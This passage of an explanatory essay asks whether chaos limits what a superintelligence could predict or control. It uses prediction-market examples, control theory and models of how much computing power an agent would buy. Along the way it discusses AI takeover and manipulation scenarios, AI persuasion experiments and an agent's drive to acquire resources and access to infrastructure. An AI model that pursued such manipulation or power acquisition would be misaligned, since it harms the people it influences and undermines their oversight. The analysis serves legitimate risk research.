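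A defender could reply that people have already found most of the useful regularities, so a superintelligence would have little left to discover. This claim goes well beyond what chaos theory can prove. The defender would have to explain why human science should now stop making progress, and show that a cleverer agent could find no way to work around the remaining chaotic systems. Smith's essay mentions a milder version from the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Past some point, the ball is so close to a perfect sphere that further polishing hardly matters. Chollet accepts that people have not quite reached that point, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

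In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids the problem by asking how much extra intelligence would help with each kind of task. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of the idea, lists five things that slow progress even for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has collected, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits. Chaos falls under intrinsic complexity, which is only one of the five.

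The other items may often matter more. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* contrasts curing cancer, where more intelligence could plainly help, with reforming American healthcare or defence procurement. People have had ideas for those reforms for decades but have lacked the political will to enact them. An AI system that could forecast the American healthcare system perfectly would still have to persuade Congress to change it.

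### Absolute ceilings and relative advantage

A limit on how well anyone can perform a skill does not determine how far one competitor can get ahead of another, and even a small lead may be enough to win a contest. Suppose a trader makes even-money bets and knows almost nothing about how any single bet will turn out, but has a 51% chance of winning each one. The trader has about a 54% chance of being in profit after 100 bets and about a 98% chance after 10,000.

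Prediction markets already provide an example. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander reports meeting a company founder whose AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. At the time, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, but not clearly better. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence. A skilled person might need hours to find and study one mispriced market, whereas an AI system could bet on hundreds of markets a week.

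Such a lead can shrink. The founder in the same story did not expect to repeat the feat, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Adding forecasters also does not always improve forecasts. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind them.

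Smith makes a broader case that machines could transform the economy without being much cleverer than a person. Companies can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centres, and AI systems can absorb more information than any group of people can share. Neither advantage requires forecasting a chaotic system beyond its prediction horizon. Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes extremely smooth mirrors using thousands of small tricks spread among its employees, many of whom could not explain what they do. An AI system connected to sensors throughout a factory might learn such tricks far faster than a rival's staff could.

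Barak and Edelman answer that people would have the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They treat chess as an exception that depends on the speed of calculation. In a few practical jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people already leave the fast part to narrow automatic systems and supervise the whole.

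However, chess shows that the human in such a team can stop contributing. Teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone, but *AI Is Not Normal Technology* dates the end of that advantage to about 2013. If a person has to approve every move, the team may also react more slowly than an opponent that works alone, and even a short delay can do harm in an unstable system.

Heninger, whose own work emphasises the limits of prediction, doubts that people with narrow AI could compete successfully with a superintelligence. Many things that people do badly do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. He thinks Barak and Edelman show that the gap in ability may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

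Forecasting offers a partial test of how large such gaps can become, and Alexander considers Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about political forecasting an important test case. If AI systems reach the level of the best human forecasters and then stop improving, humans may be near the limits of other skills too. If the systems keep improving, that becomes much less likely. In July 2026, Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

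### The plans that chaos does rule out

The argument does hold against one kind of plan, in which an agent acts once and relies on a long, exact chain of consequences. If a plan has twenty steps that must all turn out as predicted, and each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, the whole plan has about a 12% chance of working. In a chaotic system, each prediction's chance of being right falls with every step, because later steps lie further beyond the prediction horizon.

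Now suppose the agent can watch what happens and try each step a second time if it fails. If the two attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 82% of the time. The agent has replaced one long forecast with a series of short ones, as a controller does when it steers an unstable system, without getting any better at predicting.

Heninger gives the example of an AI system that sets off a catastrophe with one remark. The example depends on a single long forecast, but he acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on such scenarios. A capable planner would also know about chaos. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay observed that a system asked to solve a problem would look for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

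Chaos probably also rules out manipulation that depends on an exact copy of someone's brain. Heninger applies this to an imagined threat in which an AI claims to be running copies of its victim so exact that the victim cannot tell whether they are the original.

Ordinary persuasion does not require such a copy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, so this result does not refute it. They object that in many tests of AI persuasion, participants stand to lose nothing or very little, such as a £20 bonus they give to charity.

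Plans that can survive chaos have a weakness, because the agent has to keep observing and intervening. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay found this hopeful. If an AI system could influence someone only by constantly renewing its efforts, the influence might fade after the person spent some time out of its reach. Defenders who react quickly could also undo a disturbance planned by a much cleverer opponent, unless the disturbance disabled them first.

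## How forecasting limits change the incentive to acquire computing power

An agent that keeps watching and correcting needs frequent short forecasts and may have little use for long ones. The value it places on computing power therefore depends partly on how much it would gain from longer forecasts.

### What a longer forecast is worth

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster during the Second World War. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead, and the unit's statisticians found that these forecasts did no better than chance. The forecasters asked to stop making them. As Arrow remembered it, the reply was roughly that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

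Millner and Heyen (2018) retell the story in a working paper and think that many planners make a milder version of the general's mistake. These planners see that the distant future is uncertain and conclude that they need better forecasts of it, forgetting that they can change their plans later. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) contains the final version of a model that compares the value of short and long forecasts.

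In the model, an agent chooses a number X at each step, such as a factory's output. The best value for that step, θ, depends on outside conditions such as prices, which the agent does not know exactly. Its loss for the step is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first term penalises choices that suit conditions badly, and the second penalises changing the choice, with α setting the weight of that penalty. Because the second term squares the change, one change of ten units adds ten times as much loss as ten changes of one unit, so early warning helps by letting the agent adjust gradually. The agent also discounts the future, multiplying a loss by β for each step of delay.

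At every step, the agent receives a new forecast for each future step. For example, a company with a poor forecast of prices ten months ahead will get a new forecast of those prices each month until then.

The agent's best choice is a weighted average of its previous choice and its estimates of present and future conditions. If α is 3 and β is 0.95, Millner and Heyen's formula gives 58% of the weight to the previous choice, 19% to present conditions, 11% to conditions one step ahead and 6% to conditions two steps ahead. Conditions ten steps ahead get about 0.05%. Yet this value of α already penalizes adjustment so heavily that the variance of the agent's choices is less than a tenth of the variance in the best values.

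Millner and Heyen compared lead times by giving the agent a fixed budget of forecast precision to divide among them. The agent put most of the budget into forecasts one to four steps ahead. It put very little into forecasts more than ten steps ahead, even when adjustment costs were very high.

This result depends on later forecasts being able to make up for poor earlier ones. If they could not, long-range forecasts would often be worth more, because they reduce a greater uncertainty and leave more time to adjust gradually. Long-range forecasts are also worth more if all the forecasts together add little to what the agent already knows, though Millner and Heyen consider that case unrealistic.

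A "step" here is the time between forecast updates. Ten steps are ten days for a daily weather forecast but two and a half years for a quarterly forecast of inflation. The budget is also only a way to measure the benefits of precision, and it ignores the resources needed to achieve it. In a chaotic system, precision requires far more resources at long lead times, so a real buyer should favour short ones even more strongly.

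Control theory has a similar result for an agent steering a system through a series of disturbances. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a broad class of linear systems, the value of each further step of exact foresight falls exponentially. Over a task of T steps, a controller needs to see only about log T steps ahead to keep its total loss within a fixed amount of what it would be with perfect foresight.

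The value of foresight can be calculated for a simple system in which a controller pushes against errors that double at every step. Suppose random disturbances arrive independently, and the penalty at each step is the square of the controller's distance from the target plus the square of its push. In units of the disturbances' variance, the average penalty per step is 4.24 with no foresight. It falls to 0.81 if the controller can see one disturbance ahead, 0.31 with two and 0.24 with three. Unlimited foresight would reduce it only to 0.22. Although the system is very unstable, the controller can deal with most disturbances when they are close.

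*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) finds that the effect of forecast errors on control shrinks exponentially with lead time. According to *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024), even poor long-range forecasts can help, as long as their errors grow more slowly than exponentially. In a chaotic system, errors do grow exponentially until they level off, so a controller that treats a long forecast as accurate may do worse. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports simulations of this trade-off, though not in a chaotic system. With noisy predictions, the controller did best looking 20 steps ahead. It did worse with 10 steps, and results worsened between 30 and 100.

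### Decisions that cannot wait

Long-range forecasts are worth much more to an agent that can't change its decisions later. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and cannot switch two months later.

Researchers tested the value of such forecasts by giving some farmers in India a long-range monsoon forecast. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* explains that farmers who expect early rain may plant more land and more valuable crops, and may lose that investment if the rain is late. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* reports that farmers for whom the forecast was bad news had $560 more in savings, net of debt. Those who received good news cultivated more land but made no more profit, because they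 spent more on inputs.

Decisions such as building a dam or launching a spacecraft are hard to reverse. Building in stages or waiting for better information can make them more flexible, but delay has drawbacks too. A superintelligence would therefore still have some use for long-range forecasts, and would value them most before making commitments it could not undo.

Millner and Heyen's model also leaves out some reasons to look far ahead. It assumes that a mistake of a given size does the same harm under all conditions, so it gives no special value to foreseeing a disaster. It also assumes that the agent's choices do not affect the conditions it forecasts, and Millner and Heyen caution that their lessons apply less to large entities whose actions affect those conditions. A superintelligence that could move markets would be such an entity. It would have to forecast the effects of its own actions,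 though it could also favour actions whose effects are easy to foresee.

### How much computing an agent would buy

Suppose an agent buys C units of computation at a price of c each, and each unit of forecast horizon is worth B to it. The agent keeps buying until one more unit of computation adds only c in value. How C changes with B depends on how computation lengthens the forecast.

In this example, which uses invented amounts, C measures computing power in copies of a weather service's present computer, each costing $100 million a year. One computer can forecast ten days ahead. The example compares an agent that gains $1 billion a year from each extra day of forecast with one that gains $100 billion.

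**No ceiling.** In ordinary chaos, if measurement error is negligible and more computing steadily reduces the remaining error, the horizon grows as a ln C. The agent maximises

aB ln C − cC

One more unit of computation is worth aB/C, so the agent stops when this equals c. Its best purchase is

C = aB/c

Historically, each extra day of weather forecast took about thirty times as much computing, so *a* = 1/ln 30, or 0.29 days. The agent with $1 billion a day at stake buys 2.9 computers and forecasts 10.3 days ahead, while the agent with $100 billion a day at stake buys 294 and forecasts 11.7 days ahead. The purchase rises in proportion to the stakes, even though the extra 291 computers add less than a day and a half to the forecast.

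**A ceiling.** Now suppose the horizon approaches a maximum, with a remaining shortfall of kC^(−p). Here k is the shortfall with one computer, and p measures how quickly more computing closes it. One more unit is worth BkpC^(−p−1), so the best purchase is

C = (Bkp/c)^(1/(1+p))

If the ceiling is 15 days, k is 5 days. If halving the shortfall takes 64 times the computation, as in the earlier estimate based on Kolmogorov's theory, p is 1/6. The agent then buys 6.2 computers at the lower stakes, for a horizon of 11.3 days, and 319 at the higher stakes, for a horizon of 13.1 days.

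A hundredfold rise in the stakes therefore raises the amount of computing purchased 52-fold, compared with tenfold if p were 1. The more computing a forecast needs to get closer to its ceiling, the less the ceiling restrains demand. No single p describes real forecasts exactly. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) tracks how the exponent relating error to computing changes as AI weather forecasts run further ahead.

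**Poor sensors.** *Living Together* (2017) observes that real predictors almost always lack most of the data they need. Suppose errors double every two days, and the error from imperfect calculation starts at a tenth of the measurement error. Doubling the computing halves the calculation error but leaves the measurement error as it was. By the error budget for chaotic systems, unlimited computing would then extend the forecast by

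2 log₂(1.1) = 0.28 days

or less than seven hours. The agent buys 1.6 computers at the lower stakes and 17 at the higher ones, so its purchase grows roughly with the square root of the stakes. The second purchase extends its forecast by less than four hours compared with the first.

| What limits the forecast | Computers bought at $1 billion a day | Horizon | Computers bought at $100 billion a day | Horizon |
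|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, with no ceiling | 2.9 | 10.3 days | 294 | 11.7 days |
| Computing, with a 15-day ceiling | 6.2 | 11.3 days | 319 | 13.1 days |
| Mainly measurement | 1.6 | 10.1 days | 17 | 10.3 days |

All three calculations assume that every extra day is worth the same, which Millner and Heyen's results make doubtful. If each extra day is instead worth half as much as the one before, the total value of foresight has a ceiling even without a physical limit on forecasting, and the formula for a ceiling applies. With a still equal to 0.29 days, raising the stakes 100-fold would then raise the purchase of computing power about 46-fold. Demand can therefore remain sensitive to the stakes even when the value of longer forecasts falls steeply.

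### From limited foresight to lower demand

The argument that chaos weakens the incentive to acquire computing power combines three claims: chaos limits prediction, it makes additional computing power less valuable for prediction, and it reduces total demand for computing power.

Chaos alone does not impose a finite cap, though physical noise can, and the way errors grow in turbulence probably does for the weather.

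At some levels of spending, another computer can be worth more to an agent with a forecasting ceiling than to an agent without one. In the illustration, the agent with a 15-day ceiling buys more computers than the agent with no ceiling, at both levels of stakes. The illustration's numbers favour the agent with the ceiling, since thirty times the computing gains it 2.2 days instead of the historical one day. But they are enough to show that a ceiling does not determine how steeply forecasts improve below it. Once each agent has about 520 computers, diminishing returns make the next one worth less to the agent with the ceiling.

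Faster chaos can reduce demand for computing power even without a ceiling. In the formula aB/c, a is inversely proportional to the Lyapunov exponent, so doubling the rate at which errors grow halves the optimal purchase. But demand can be higher for a chaotic system than for one that is easy to predict. The planets move so predictably that someone who needs only next year's eclipses would gain almost nothing from a bigger machine. Weather services buy supercomputers because the weather is hard to predict but can still be forecast.

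Chaos can also increase an agent's demand for computing power if the agent needs a forecast of a fixed length. If each extra day of forecasting takes thirty times as much computing power, an agent that can forecast ten days ahead but must forecast twelve needs 900 times as much as it has now. It will acquire that much if the task is valuable enough and otherwise give up the task.

If an agent needs less computing power for forecasting, its total demand falls only if other uses don't make up the difference. Suppose an agent uses 20% of its computing power for long forecasts, and chaos leads it to halve that amount. Its total demand falls by 10% if it gives up the spare machines, and stays the same if it finds other work for them that is worth their cost.

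### Spending on sensors and control

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) examines how an agent could improve its own predictions and concludes that it would mainly need faster hardware and better data. An agent can improve its algorithms by itself, but only until they make perfect use of the data and hardware it has. To improve its predictions further, it must acquire new data and hardware from its surroundings.

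Benthall uses limits on prediction to argue against Bostrom's claim that a system could rapidly make itself more intelligent. If a system's intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, growth is exponential. If each improvement also becomes harder to find in proportion to the intelligence already gained, growth approaches a steady rate. This could happen if data and hardware become harder to find. The argument concerns how fast a system can improve, and an agent that needs outside hardware and data to predict better still has a reason to acquire them, even if it can do so only slowly.

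In the example with poor sensors, better measurement also makes computers more valuable. At the lower stakes, halving the measurement error adds about 1.8 days to the forecast. It also raises the optimal amount of computing to buy by 40%, because calculation then causes a larger share of the error. With perfect sensors, the agent would buy 29 computers instead of 1.6. Spending on sensors instead of computers can therefore lead the agent to buy more computers later.

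Processing sensor data also takes computing power, often against a deadline. Suppose a forecaster places sensors one metre apart throughout a cubic kilometre of turbulent air. If each of the billion sensors reports three components of the wind once a second, at 16 bits per component, together they produce six gigabytes a second. The forecaster has to process each reading within seconds, before the smallest measured eddies turn over. The extra data extends the forecast by only about two minutes compared with sensors 125 metres apart.

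Control can take much less computing than forecasting, and a sea wall needs none once it is built. An agent that builds sea walls instead of forecasting storms could therefore want fewer computers but more concrete, so its overall demand for resources might not fall.

Moving money from computing to sensors and actuators may also bring an agent into closer contact with people. A computer can run almost anywhere with power and cooling, but sensors and actuators have to be near what they measure or move. An agent that wanted to steer a national economy might need access to its factories, payment systems and ports.

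### When demand falls and when it only moves

Many valuable uses of computing power don't require long forecasts of chaotic systems. A mathematical proof, such as the Navier-Stokes result, doesn't depend on measuring starting conditions. An engineer can use computing to predict the average performance of millions of turbine blade designs, then test the best few. Chaos may make the exact flow around each blade unpredictable while leaving its average lift predictable enough to choose a design. Searches for proofs and designs also have diminishing returns, but for reasons other than the predictability horizon.

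Forecasting limits would reduce an agent's demand for computing if its task were limited and depended mainly on forecasts. An AI system whose only goal is to protect one city from floods is an example. The damage it can prevent is limited, and its pumps can respond within hours. Once it has good walls, enough gauges and a reliable forecast for the next few days, a longer forecast would rarely change what it does. If the weather were predictable months ahead, it might buy computers to plan maintenance around storms. The predictability horizon rules out such forecasts, so the system loses that reason to buy computers, and it has no other use for them, such as doing mathematics or entering new markets.

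Cheaper hardware strengthens this case. In the example with a 15-day ceiling, if the price of computing falls a hundredfold and the stakes stay fixed, the agent buys 52 times as much computing but spends about half as much. With no ceiling, its spending would stay the same, at aB. If better machines also use less energy and material for each calculation, the agent's use of physical resources can fall too.

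If an agent has an open-ended goal, such as increasing its wealth or knowledge without limit, forecasting limits are much more likely to shift its demand for computing power to other uses than to reduce that demand. As the agent grows, more depends on its forecasts, and a slightly better forecast may be worth a great deal if it trades against rivals. Beyond the forecasting horizon, it can use computers to estimate the odds of rare events, design better equipment or process data from new sensors. The agent can accept every physical limit on prediction and still want more computing power, because the general argument for acquiring it does not require forecasts of one exact future.

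Chaos could reduce even this agent's total demand for computing, but only if forecasting chaotic systems were the best use of its next computer and the best alternative use of the money lay outside computing, such as in sensors or sea walls. Millner and Heyen's results make this more plausible for an agent that can adjust cheaply, because short forecasts already give it most of the benefit of forecasting. But if its next best investment is searching for better materials or running a larger ensemble of forecasts, it will still buy the computer.
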